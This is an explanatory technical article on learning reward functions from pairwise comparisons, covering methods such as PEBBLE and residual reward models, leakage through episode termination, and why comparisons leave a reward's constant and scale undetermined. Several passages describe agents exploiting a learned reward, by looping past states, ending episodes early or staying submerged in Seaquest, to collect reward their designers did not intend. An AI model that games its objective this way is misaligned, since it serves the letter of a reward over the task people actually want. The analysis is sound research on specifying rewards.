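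Longer clips carried more information per comparison but less per frame. They require no extra effort from an oracle, so a simulation alone would not show how long clips should be. Human raters needed some time just to understand a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their rating time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest length for which this was true.

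In the other test, the oracle gave each clip's true total reward instead of comparing clips, and the network learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though they contain less information.

Christiano and colleagues suspect the cause is that the size of the rewards varies so much. Suppose early clips have total rewards of about 2 and later ones about 200. An error of 10% on a later clip adds 400 to the squared error, while predicting 0 for an early clip adds only 4. Training then concentrates on the large totals and neglects the distinctions an agent needs early on. A comparison depends only on which clip has the larger total.

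On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, this difficulty disappeared. Comparisons and totals gave clearly different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better. Comparisons therefore have advantages beyond being convenient for humans, though convenience may be the main one on tasks with evenly sized rewards.

### Starting from demonstrations

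The agent's learning algorithm matters too, because the reward keeps changing under it. Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from fresh experience and had coped with changing rewards before. They used one called A2C on Atari and another called TRPO on the robots. Ibarz and colleagues took a different route, as this comparison of their Atari experiments sets out:

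| | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Three, averaged | One |
| Choice of pairs | Largest disagreement | Random |
| Learning algorithm | A2C | DQfD |
| Agent at the start | Untrained | Imitates human play |
| Labels kept | Latest 3,000 | All |
| Updates | Agent and reward model train side by side | They take turns, every 100,000 agent steps |

In deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), the agent estimates how much reward will follow each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. For recorded games by a human expert, an extra term in the loss pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin. The agent first learns from these recordings alone. The first 500 pairs of clips come from its imitation of the expert, so they are more varied than clips of an agent pressing buttons at random.

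The recordings can also provide labels without the oracle. In one version of the method, the program pairs each of the 1,000 clips in the initial comparisons with a random clip of human play and automatically labels the human clip as better, which adds 1,000 labels. The accuracy of these labels depends on how well the expert plays, and some may contradict the true reward.

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their method without demonstrations, which gives some idea of how much the agent's learning algorithm matters. Their agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, against 0 for the 2017 agent, and 3,000 in BeamRider, against 10,000. They also used somewhat more labels (6,800 against 5,500) and dropped the ensemble. Still, a difference in score between two such methods may well come from the agent and have little to do with how the reward model learned.

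### PEBBLE: exploring first, relabelling later

*PEBBLE* (2021) tackles the same two problems, dull early clips and a changing reward, without demonstrations. Comparing an untrained robot's twitches conveys almost nothing about walking, so PEBBLE begins with a phase of unsupervised pre-training, in which the agent receives no labels and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In the version that Lee and colleagues use in B-Pref, this reward is

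$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \ln \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where s^k is the k-th nearest state among those the agent has visited. A state at distance 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69, and one at distance 0.1 earns −2.3. The agent learns to move in many different ways, and the rater's first comparisons then involve behaviour that differs visibly. In B-Pref this phase lasts 10,000 steps.

The other change is that PEBBLE recomputes every stored reward each time it updates the reward model. PEBBLE uses SAC, an off-policy algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. This greatly reduces the interaction it needs with the environment, but the stored rewards would otherwise go out of date. If an early reward model gave a clumsy shuffle 0.8 and the current one gives it 0.1, an agent trained on the old reward would still learn to shuffle.

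Ibarz and colleagues had earlier achieved much the same effect as relabelling. Their agent also replays stored experience, up to a million steps of it, but their program stores no rewards. It computes them with the current reward model whenever the agent draws a batch to learn from.

To make the comparison fair, B-Pref gave both PEBBLE and PrefPPO unsupervised pre-training and selection by disagreement, so neither technique can explain PEBBLE's lead. The lead must come from reusing relabelled experience or from other differences between the two learning algorithms.

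### What newer methods add

Many later methods build on PEBBLE. PRIMT still uses PEBBLE's pre-training and relabelling, and Li and colleagues still describe PEBBLE as state of the art in 2026. They also note that most work in this line assumes the rater makes no errors.

Several additions change what the agent explores or which clips the rater sees. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, RUNE (2022) gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the ensemble's reward models disagree, and QPA (2024) chooses comparisons relevant to what the current policy does, because a pair that looks informative can be useless for improving that policy. Multi-Type Preference Learning (2025) focuses on labels that rate two clips as equal, and trains the model to predict similar rewards for both. The ordinary loss already pushes the model in that direction, so only the emphasis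 on these labels is new.

*UBP2* (2026) changes the agent more thoroughly, by having it learn a model of how its environment responds to actions and use uncertainty to direct its exploration. Earlier methods of this kind relied on recorded behaviour or a model trained in advance. UBP2 starts with neither, and its designers believe it is the first model-based method to learn the reward from scratch.

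Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start instead from a guess at the reward. The agent's reward is the sum of this fixed guess and a learned correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

The labels train only the correction r′, which a final layer keeps between −1 and 1. The guess r⁰ can be a simple formula, such as the negative sum of the distances from a robot's gripper to an object and from the object to its goal. It can also be a reward learned from demonstrations or code written by OpenAI's language model GPT-5. The method keeps PEBBLE's relabelling but skips the pre-training, since the guess already gives the agent a reward to learn from.

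Cao and colleagues tested it on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each and a scripted rater that used the true reward. All three kinds of guess did significantly better than plain PEBBLE. The language model's code worked best on the arm tasks that used position readings, but led to slower learning than the simple formula on a walking task. Adding a correction also worked better than retraining the guess. The researchers took a reward learned from demonstrations of pressing a button. Success stalled at 20% when they fine-tuned that reward on labels, but reached 100% when they added a learned correction to the original reward instead.

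These gains come partly from information that PEBBLE never receives. On an arm task, a guessed formula that includes the right distances provides much of the correct reward, and the method will help less on tasks where the reward is harder to guess. However, the researchers report that it tolerates a guess with its sign reversed.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) addresses the case where several raters supply the labels and some are unreliable. It simulates five experts within PEBBLE's loop and learns how far to trust each one. In one test, two experts follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, two answer at random with β = 0, and one has β = −1, which makes it favour the worse clip. On a two-legged walker, the researchers varied both the mix of experts and the number of comparisons, from 500 to 5,000. Extra comparisons helped when a majority of the experts were reliable, but not when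 adversarial experts dominated.

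## What episode ends reveal and what comparisons leave undetermined

Even when the true reward is hidden, an agent can still get clues about its task from the termination condition, a rule in many environments that ends an episode because of something the agent did. In CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, the episode ends when the pole tips over. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, it ends when the car reaches the top. These are variable-horizon tasks, whose episodes can differ in length, unlike fixed-horizon tasks, where every episode runs for the same number of steps.

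The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and comparisons, gives the practical reason for ending episodes early. Once the pole has fallen, nothing the agent does will change the outcome, so ending the episode there means more of the training data comes from moments when its actions still matter. But a designer has to write each rule with the goal of the task in mind, so the rule reveals part of that goal.

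Episode ends can make reward learning look better or worse in a test than it is. An agent may do well with a reward model that has learned almost nothing, because the termination condition supplied the rest of the information it needed. It may also do badly even when its reward model agrees with every label, because comparisons can leave open whether a longer episode is better or worse.

### One bit is enough

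A reinforcement learning algorithm adds up rewards until the episode ends and counts nothing after that. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this convention in its definition of a task, where a terminal state leads only to itself and has a reward of zero. The time after an episode ends is therefore worth zero, whatever the reward model has learned about everything else.

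A reward model that has learned nothing might output 0.7 at every step. In CartPole, an agent that drops the pole after 20 steps would then collect 14, and one that balances it for 200 steps would collect 140, so training on this constant reward teaches the agent to balance the pole. If the output were −0.7 at every step, the agent would learn to finish as soon as possible, which in MountainCar means reaching the top of the hill. Learning a single bit, the sign of the reward, is therefore enough to solve either task, as the imitation documentation points out, and a random guess would get the sign right half the time.

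Atari games have the same weakness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was the error in their own predictions of what would happen next. The researchers wanted to give these agents no information about the score, but realised that the signal marking the end of a game would leak it. In Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score, because an agent can stay alive only by returning the ball, and the ball breaks bricks. If the reward at each step is negative, the agent tries to end the game as quickly as possible.

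Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal, so that dying became an ordinary transition back to the opening screen. Their agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start of the game most often and could predict it best. Agents trained with one version of the method, without the score or the end signal, outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. An agent can evidently learn much of a game's objective without anyone judging its play.

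Christiano and colleagues found that termination conditions conveyed information about the task when the reward was hidden. They removed these conditions so that the benefit of that information would not be mistaken for learning from the labels.

The leak matters less when the termination condition covers less of the task. For example, if an episode ends when a robot falls over but the robot's task is to solve a Rubik's cube, the agent still has nearly everything to learn. According to the imitation library's documentation, variable-horizon tests are acceptable in such cases if researchers disclose the leak prominently.

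### What GAIL learns from no demonstrations

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured how well an agent can perform through this effect alone. They studied GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of comparisons. In GAIL, a network called the discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert rather than the agent. A common choice for the agent's reward is −ln(1 − D), which is never negative. It is close to zero for behaviour unlike the expert's and grows as the resemblance increases.

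In one experiment, the researchers replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for everything. The agent saw no demonstrations and received a reward of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, at every step. On Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, the agent still reached a true return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. This was better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions. Without this check, a researcher could easily have credited that return to what GAIL learns from demonstrations.

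The same formula does harm when a task calls for speed. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so the best estimate of D for it is 0.5. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never steps back from 2 to 1, so D is 0 for that step.

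These estimates give rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the two routes earn:

$$\text{direct: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 = 1.78$$

$$\text{loop: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 = 2.44$$

The agent earns more by looping than by imitating the expert. On simulated arm tasks that required speed, such as reaching a block in as few frames as possible, GAIL with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

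Other reward formulas have other biases. The reward ln D is always negative, so a robot that should stay upright learns to fall because that ends the episode. A related method called AIRL uses ln D − ln(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

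*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* learns a reward for the absorbing state, an artificial state that an ended episode enters and never leaves. This corrects the bias caused by counting the end of an episode as zero by default. However, the termination condition still leaks information about the task, and every algorithm can now exploit that information equally well.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, argue that existing GAIL rewards fail on goal-directed tasks with several terminal states. If some endings are good and others bad, one bit should not be enough, since the agent must also learn which ending to seek.

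### A pair of tasks that exposes the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of very small tasks that each test one property of a learning algorithm. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, share a three-state environment. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states until ten steps have passed, or move from the second to the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the best policy is to continue for all ten steps. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. An algorithm biased towards long episodes will succeed on the first task and fail on the second.

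Two of three publicly available implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, with 15 runs per task. The third did the opposite. In an ordinary benchmark of tasks that reward survival, the first two would look like better imitators, even though the difference might come only from the sign of a formula.

Freire and colleagues also tested an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method, with an exact oracle supplying the labels. Its results ranged from random to expert level across runs of the same task. Every clip had the same length and every step had the same reward, so all clips tied. The oracle's labels were therefore correct but gave no information about the sign of the reward. They could not move the reward model away from its random starting values, and some runs did well because they happened to start with the right sign.

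### A constant that cancels

The same gap exists in any task, because comparisons of equally long clips never fix the zero point of the reward. Add a constant c to the true reward at every step. A clip of H steps then gains cH in total, and so does the clip beside it:

$$(G_A + cH) - (G_B + cH) = G_A - G_B$$

An exact oracle uses only the sign of this difference, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only its value, so adding the constant changes neither the oracle's labels nor the choice probabilities of a rater who chooses at random. This is also true with discounting within the clip, since both clips gain the same discounted sum. The constant also cancels in the reward model's loss. If one network's predictions are higher than another's by exactly 5 at every step, the two fit the labels equally well, however many labels are collected.

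Skalse and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit even an unlimited amount of data. This ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same best policy. For example, adding a constant c to the reward at each step of a fixed-horizon task with T steps adds cT to every episode's total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. When episodes vary in length, a positive c adds more to longer episodes, which can change the ranking.

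Suppose an agent in a maze receives −1 per step until it reaches the exit, and compare an episode that finds the exit in 5 steps with one that wanders for 100:

| Constant added | Reward per step | Exit after 5 steps | Wandering for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −100 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −50 |
| 2 | +1 | +5 | +100 |

All three rewards produce the same labels for clips from inside the maze. An agent trained on either of the first two learns to leave, while an agent trained on the last learns to stay inside as long as it can. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example of this kind in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and warn that tasks that can end early are often vulnerable to this problem.

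A small constant can be enough to reverse a choice. If one episode is better than another by a margin m but shorter by n steps, any constant above m/n makes the longer one look better. In the maze, m and n are both 95, so the threshold is 1. If the exit gave a bonus of 50, the margin would be 145 and the threshold about 1.5. If a robot finishes a task 500 steps sooner in one episode than in another, and the margin is only 5, the threshold is 0.01.

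The labels can determine the constant only if some clips run past the end of an episode. Knox and colleagues included such clips in their training data and set the reward after the end to zero. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with simulated labels, reward models fitted to comparisons of total reward did worse without these clips.

### Why a zero average is not neutral

The labels don't determine the constant, so some other part of the program sets it. Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to average zero. Other methods pass the network's output through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, or penalise large weights. Knox and colleagues object that the papers using these methods do not discuss the methods' assumptions about the task.

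The assumption behind a zero average is easy to work out. Let r̄ be the average predicted reward before the shift. If an episode has T steps left and the agent plays at its average level, the reward it can expect from continuing is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat r_t - \bar r) \approx T\bar r - T\bar r = 0$$

Ending the episode immediately is also worth zero, whether it ends in success or a crash. The agent therefore has no reason to continue unless it expects to do better than average, and if it expects to do worse, it gains by ending the episode.

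In the maze, every step has the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves zero everywhere and nothing rewards the agent for finding the exit. A walking robot might earn 3 per step when it walks well and 1 when it stumbles. If it does each half the time, the average is 2 and the shifted rewards are +1 and −1. If the robot can only stumble through its last 50 steps, it would earn 50 in true reward by carrying on and 0 by falling over, which ends the episode. With the shifted rewards, it would earn −50 by carrying on and 0 by falling, so training pushes it to fall.

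The dividing line also moves as the agent improves, because the average rises and behaviour that was once worth continuing becomes worth cutting short. None of this happens when every episode has the same length, because the agent then cannot avoid low rewards by ending the episode.

Comparisons of single-step clips also don't determine the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. A single step has no later rewards to discount, so its label is the same for every discount factor, even though the best policy may depend on it. According to Knox and colleagues, the best-known work on language models uses single-step clips.

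### Order without size

An exact oracle prefers the clip with the higher total reward, whether the totals are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100, so its labels don't determine how large a gap the reward model should predict. When no labels contradict each other, widening the predicted gap between two clips can always lower the Bradley–Terry loss a little further. The size of the gap therefore depends largely on the penalty on large weights and on how long training lasts.

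Knox and colleagues prove that this can make the best policy impossible to recover, even with unlimited labels and with clips that include the end of the episode. In their example, the agent makes one choice, and every outcome ends the episode. The safe action always earns 0, while the risky action earns −10 half the time and a prize the other half.

The risky action is better than the safe one if the prize is 11, when it earns 0.5 on average, but worse if the prize is 9, when it earns −0.5. An exact oracle compares outcomes, and in both cases it prefers the prize to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. A reward model that predicts a prize of 9 therefore fits every label even when the true prize is 11, and an agent trained on it will wrongly choose the safe action. Longer clips would not help, because nothing happens after the choice.

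Randomness makes the example simple, but the problem can arise without it. In a second version of the same proof, the agent can end the episode directly or take a two-step detour. Suppose the direct step has a reward of −10 and each detour step has a reward of −4. The detour is better, with a total of −8. If each detour step had a reward of −6, the detour would be worse, with a total of −12. An oracle that compares single steps would give the same labels in both cases, since −4 and −6 are both better than −10.

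In this second example, two-step clips would resolve the ambiguity, because the oracle would compare the whole detour with the direct ending. Ranking sums of rewards can provide information about the rewards' sizes that ranking single rewards does not. However, Knox and colleagues show that for any fixed clip length, one can build a similar task with a longer detour.

Their experiments are consistent with this. In 30 grid worlds with exact labels based on total reward, longer clips, up to 20 steps, generally led to better policies. Part of the benefit may have come from episode endings. A clip of 20 random moves is more likely than a clip of one to run past the end of an episode, which helps determine the constant.

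### How random errors supply the missing sizes

A rater that sometimes errs can reveal more than one that never does, as long as its errors depend on how close the clips are. If a rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula and prefers clip A with probability p, the gap between the totals is

$$G_A - G_B = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An exact oracle always picks the better clip, so p is 1 for that clip and the formula gives no finite value for the gap. With a random rater, one can calculate the gap from how often each clip wins.

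If all amounts in the safe-or-risky choice are divided by ten, the loss is −1 and the prize is either 1.1 or 0.9. With β at 1, the rater prefers the safe result to the loss 73% of the time. It prefers the prize to the safe result 75% of the time if the prize is 1.1, and 71% of the time if it is 0.9. So if the rater prefers the prize to the safe result more often than it prefers the safe result to the loss, the prize is 1.1 and the risk is worth taking. Telling 75% from 71% with reasonable confidence takes about 500 labels comparing the prize with the safe result.

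In the original units, the same rater would be nearly useless for estimating the sizes of the prizes. It would wrongly reject a prize of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons and a prize of 9 about once in 8,000, so a few thousand labels would probably contain no errors. Estimating sizes requires fairly frequent errors, so the gaps cannot be much larger than 1/β.

B-Pref's Mistake teacher picks the better clip 90% of the time, whether the clips' total rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100, so its fixed error rate would give no information about how far apart the totals are.

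Knox and colleagues tested the effect in small grid worlds that contained a safe cell worth 50 and risky cells where the agent won or lost with equal probability. They generated 3,000 labels from total reward for each world, either exactly or with the Bradley–Terry formula at β = 1, and counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal:

| Win | Loss | Average of a risky cell | Near-optimal with exact labels | Near-optimal with random errors |
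|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Random errors turned failure into success only in the last case. The success with a win of 100 and a loss of 1 is not very informative, because the risky cells were worth almost as much as the safe one. The failure with a win of 1,000 is consistent with the arithmetic, since the rater would practically never err on gaps of hundreds. But the gaps in the last row are just as large, so the arithmetic does not explain why random errors helped there.

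Labeling clips by the regret of their decisions avoids both difficulties. If the prize is 11, the risky action is the right decision, so a rater using regret prefers it even in a clip where the agent loses 10. If the prize is 9, the rater prefers the safe action. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the labels whenever it changes which decisions are best. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret labels always determines the best policies, whether or not the labels contain random errors.

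The proof requires regret to be measured by what an action earns on average, as in Dong and colleagues' advantage labels. The optimality gap from *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses the outcome that occurred, so in the safe-or-risky task it would still favour the lucky clip.

In tasks without randomness, the practical difference between labels based on total reward and labels based on regret can be small. Across 100 deterministic grid worlds where some clips ran past the end of an episode, 3,000 simulated labels led to near-optimal policies in 91 worlds when based on total reward and in 96 when based on regret. With only 30 labels, the figures were 73 and 83.

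## Hiding episode ends and adding a penalty

Christiano and colleagues avoided these problems by removing every termination condition from their tasks, so the agent could not lengthen or shorten an episode. They subtracted a penalty from the true reward whenever an episode would have ended, and the agent could learn of this penalty only through the labels. Ibarz and colleagues used the same procedure on Atari a year later. It stops episode ends from leaking information about the task and makes a constant added to the reward harmless. But somebody now has to decide how large the penalty for failure should be, and comparisons convey that size poorly.

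### The procedure on Atari

When a game ends during training, the following happens:

1. The game resets to its opening screen, as it would in any other experiment.
2. The agent receives no signal that the game has ended, just as it received none when it lost a life. The opening screen simply follows the last screen of the old game.
3. In every game except Pong, the program adds a penalty to the true reward at this point.
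4. If a clip containing this point goes to the oracle, the oracle counts the penalty in the clip's total, so the clip will usually lose the comparison.
5. The reward model learns from such labels to predict a low reward for screens near the end of a game, and the agent learns to avoid them.

The agent therefore experiences each training round as one continuous episode. Ibarz and colleagues use rounds of 100,000 agent steps, or nearly two hours of play, and the agent cannot change this length.

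Hiding the end of an episode also stops the learning algorithm from cutting off future reward when the agent dies. Ibarz and colleagues' algorithm normally multiplies future reward by 0.99 at each step and by 0 at the end of an episode, so an agent that dies loses all the reward that could have followed. When the end is hidden, the rewards of the next game follow on from those of the last. Dying then reduces future reward only by the penalty and whatever the agent loses by starting again.

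Neither paper gives the size of the penalty, though Ibarz and colleagues call it small. Christiano and colleagues clipped each Atari reward to between −1 and 1, but they do not say whether they did this before or after adding the penalty. If they did it after, the end of a game counted for no more than a single lost point.

Their appendix lists the standard wrappers for Atari, small programs that sit between the game and the agent. One of them ends the episode when a life is lost, without resetting the game, which seems to conflict with hiding life losses from the agent. Perhaps the wrapper marked each lost life as an episode end, another program hid the mark from the agent, and the oracle applied the penalty every time. In that case, a game with several lives would have several penalties. Or the list may just describe the usual set-up, which the researchers then changed.

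Ibarz and colleagues omit this wrapper from their own list and describe a penalty "at the end of a game". They also note that the true reward in Montezuma's Revenge does not punish deaths, which is consistent with applying the penalty once per game.

Neither team explains the exception for Pong. A likely reason is that a game of Pong ends when either player reaches 21 points, so it also ends when the agent wins. Ibarz and colleagues' agents finished about 19 points ahead on average, so they won nearly all their games. With a penalty of more than one point, the oracle would have preferred a clip in which nothing happens to one in which the agent scores the winning point. Pong also needs a penalty less, since the agent already loses a point for each missed ball.

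### Robots that fall and stay down

In the standard versions of some robot tasks, an episode ends when certain quantities leave a permitted range, for example because the robot has fallen over. Christiano and colleagues replaced this rule with a penalty for leaving the range. After a fall, the simulation continues and the robot either gets up or stays where it is, whereas an Atari game starts again when an episode ends.

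They do not say whether the penalty applies once or at every step outside the range. If it applies at every step, it is much easier to learn than the Atari penalty. A robot lying on the ground for a whole 50-step clip would incur it 50 times, and early in training a large share of the clips would show robots on the ground.

Removing the rule also allows behaviour that the original task would have cut off. A Hopper doing a backflip turns upside down, so a rule that ended the episode when the robot tipped too far would have stopped every attempt halfway. The researchers could train backflips from their own labels partly because the simulation kept running.

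The researchers also removed the standard tasks' deduction for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, from the robots' true reward, because a person watching a video can't see these forces. If they had left it in, the oracle would have rated one stride above another for using less force, even when the two looked identical and covered the same distance. A human rater could have given the same label only by luck.

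The change makes the simulated labels a fairer substitute for human ones. It also means returns from these experiments can't be compared directly with published returns on the standard tasks.

### The submarine that never surfaced

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. The submarine has to surface for air from time to time, and Christiano and colleagues told human raters to treat running out of air as very bad. Ibarz and colleagues report that their agent did not learn to surface under any of the training methods they compared.

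Some of those methods included recordings of an expert who evidently could surface. The seven recorded games average 74,374 points, and the lowest scored 56,510. An agent that learned from these recordings and the full set of labels scored about 500. The same learning algorithm scored 12,400 when it received the true reward. The gap is partly due to the second agent seeing a reward at every step, while the labels covered less than 1% of the first agent's experience. But Ibarz and colleagues blame the hidden episode ends for the failure to surface. The agent gains more from the extra time shooting than it loses through the penalty.

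Some invented numbers show how large the penalty would have to be. Suppose the agent hits one target a second for 20 points. At 15 steps a second, that is 1.33 points per step. With a discount of 0.99 per step, shooting for ever is worth 1.33/(1 − 0.99), or 133 points. The submarine has three seconds of air left. Surfacing would cost six seconds of shooting, while dying would cost one second before a new game starts. Ignoring any later need for air, the two choices are worth:

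| Choice | If death ends the episode | If a new game follows, before any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, then go on shooting | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Shoot until the air runs out | 48.5 | 121.5 |

With ordinary episode ends, surfacing is slightly better. When the ends are hidden, the agent that stays down gets its three seconds of shooting, worth 48.5 points, and then a new game worth another 73.0. The penalty p has to make up the difference of 67.5 points. It arrives 45 steps later, which reduces its weight to 0.99⁴⁵, or 0.636:

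$$0.636\,p > 121.5 - 54.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 106$$

So dying must cost more than about five targets. A penalty worth one or two targets would leave the agent under water.

This assumes that the submarine is on its last life. If it has one more, the penalty comes only after that life is also lost. With a minute of air per life, the penalty would be 960 steps away and count for 0.00006 of its size, so it would have to be about a million points to make the agent surface now. An agent with this discount can therefore learn very little about its earlier lives from a penalty at the end of a game. A penalty on each lost life would work much better, so it matters how Christiano and colleagues' wrapper was set.

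A penalty can also be too large. If shooting carries a 2% risk of death each second, a penalty of 1,000 points cancels the 20 points the agent earns each second, and a larger penalty makes hiding better. Human labels led to a similarly passive policy in Montezuma's Revenge, where the annotator punished deaths. In the shooting example, the useful range runs from about 100 to 1,000 points, and an experimenter would need to know a good deal about the game to choose a number inside it.

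### Why a larger penalty may not help

Raising the penalty in the oracle's reward may not change any labels. A clip lasts 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, which is long enough for at most two targets in the example, so a clip in which the game continues has a total between 0 and 40. A clip in which the game ends has a total between −50 and −10 if the penalty is 50, and between −500 and −460 if it is 500. Either way, the oracle ranks every clip with an ending below every clip without one. The reward model therefore receives the same labels, even though only the larger penalty is enough to make the agent surface.

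An exact oracle's labels show only which clip in a pair has the higher total reward. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, the reward model can therefore learn the size of a reward only from pairs that involve another reward of intermediate size. For example, the two penalties would lead to different labels if a clip with no rewards were compared with one containing both the end of a game and a 200-point bonus. The second clip would total 150 with the smaller penalty and −300 with the larger one. But an agent will hardly ever earn a large bonus within two seconds of its death.

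Endings are also uncommon in the data. The full schedule of 6,800 labels covers 13,600 clips. If a game lasts 2,000 steps, about one clip in 80 contains an ending, or about 170 clips in the whole experiment. That is probably enough to teach the reward model that endings are bad, but it provides few examples for learning how bad they are.

The same difficulty affects the rewards for surfacing. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that a second cause of the failure in Seaquest was that the labels did not convey how much more the agent earns by collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies. If the reward model had learned the relative sizes of these rewards, surfacing might have been worthwhile even with a small penalty.

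Knox and colleagues' detour example has the same form, and the direct ending is the failure. Longer clips help if they contain both the failure and enough of what the agent would do to avoid it. In the Seaquest example, a clip would have to include at least the six-second trip to the surface.

Even with a skip threshold of 0, SimTeacher drops every pair in which both clips have negative totals, so it would discard some useful pairs before labelling them. It would never compare two clips that each contain a penalised ending and little else, or two clips of a robot outside its permitted range. On a robot task with a penalty at every step, it could drop most of the early pairs, including ones that show a robot getting up beside one that lies still. When the two procedures are combined, setting the threshold below the lowest total a clip can have would avoid this.

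### A state after the end

Another approach keeps the episode ends and assigns a reward to the absorbing state that follows them. Kostrikov and colleagues learn this reward from demonstrations. Knox and colleagues learn from comparisons, but they fix the absorbing state's reward at zero and include clips that run past the end of the episode.

Clips that run past the end of an episode determine the constant added to every reward, which comparisons otherwise leave undetermined. Suppose each ordinary move on a grid earns −1, the last move, into the goal, earns 50, and each step in the absorbing state earns 0. A clip of two ordinary moves and the last one totals 48. A clip that starts one step later contains one ordinary move, the move into the goal and one step in the absorbing state. It totals 49, so the oracle prefers it. If each ordinary move earned 1 instead, the totals would be 52 and 51,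 and the oracle would prefer the original clip. The label therefore shows whether an extra move is good or bad, which no pair of clips from inside the episode can do.

Knox and colleagues discovered that they needed these clips before working out the theory. They had recruited people online to compare three-step clips from a delivery task, in which an agent crosses a grid to a destination worth 50 points and loses 50 if it runs into a sheep. When they fitted a reward to the first round of labels, assuming that people compare totals, the resulting policies were always worse than random moves. They suspected that the labels contained too little information about the points lost on each move, and collected a second round of labels with shifted clips and some other new pairs.

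With both rounds, a tenth of the labels was enough to produce a near-optimal policy every time. When the researchers removed only the pairs with shifted clips, the score fell to −12.7, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1. Reward models based on the assumption that people judge by regret did not need these clips.

Setting the reward after an episode ends to zero assumes that the rater also values that time at zero, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. A person may value it differently. For example, if a delivery robot can start another job once it finishes, its owner may value an early finish more than the saved moves alone would suggest. The experimenter supplies the zero as knowledge about the task that the labels do not contain. The assumption is safest with an oracle, which the experimenter can program to use the same zero.

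An absorbing state keeps the termination condition and the information it leaks, so it is better suited to learning a usable reward for a task that does end early than to testing how much an algorithm has learned from labels alone.

### What remains after fixing the zero

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines a case in which the rater judges by regret but the reward model is trained as if the rater compared total reward. The model then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state. An agent could use the exact optimal advantage as a reward and still find the best policy.

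Small errors can upset this, because they can make the best action worth slightly more or less than zero. Suppose the errors add up to +0.1 when an agent steps from one grid square to the next and back. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this loop forever and collect unlimited reward, so it never finishes the task. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent will always try to end the episode, even in a task where the best policy is to carry on.

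The researchers compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that chose the action with the highest learned value in each state. Loops do not affect the second agent because it does not add up rewards over time. Across 1,080 runs in 90 grid worlds, the two performed differently in 75. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent did better, given whether the best policy ends the episode.

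Adding steps in a zero-reward absorbing state brought the value of the best action closer to zero in 30 grid worlds, especially with more labels, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude in the 2023 paper that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains. Absorbing states remove the ambiguity with unlimited labels, but with a real data set it is still worth checking whether the trained agent finishes too early or not at all.

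### Making every episode the same length

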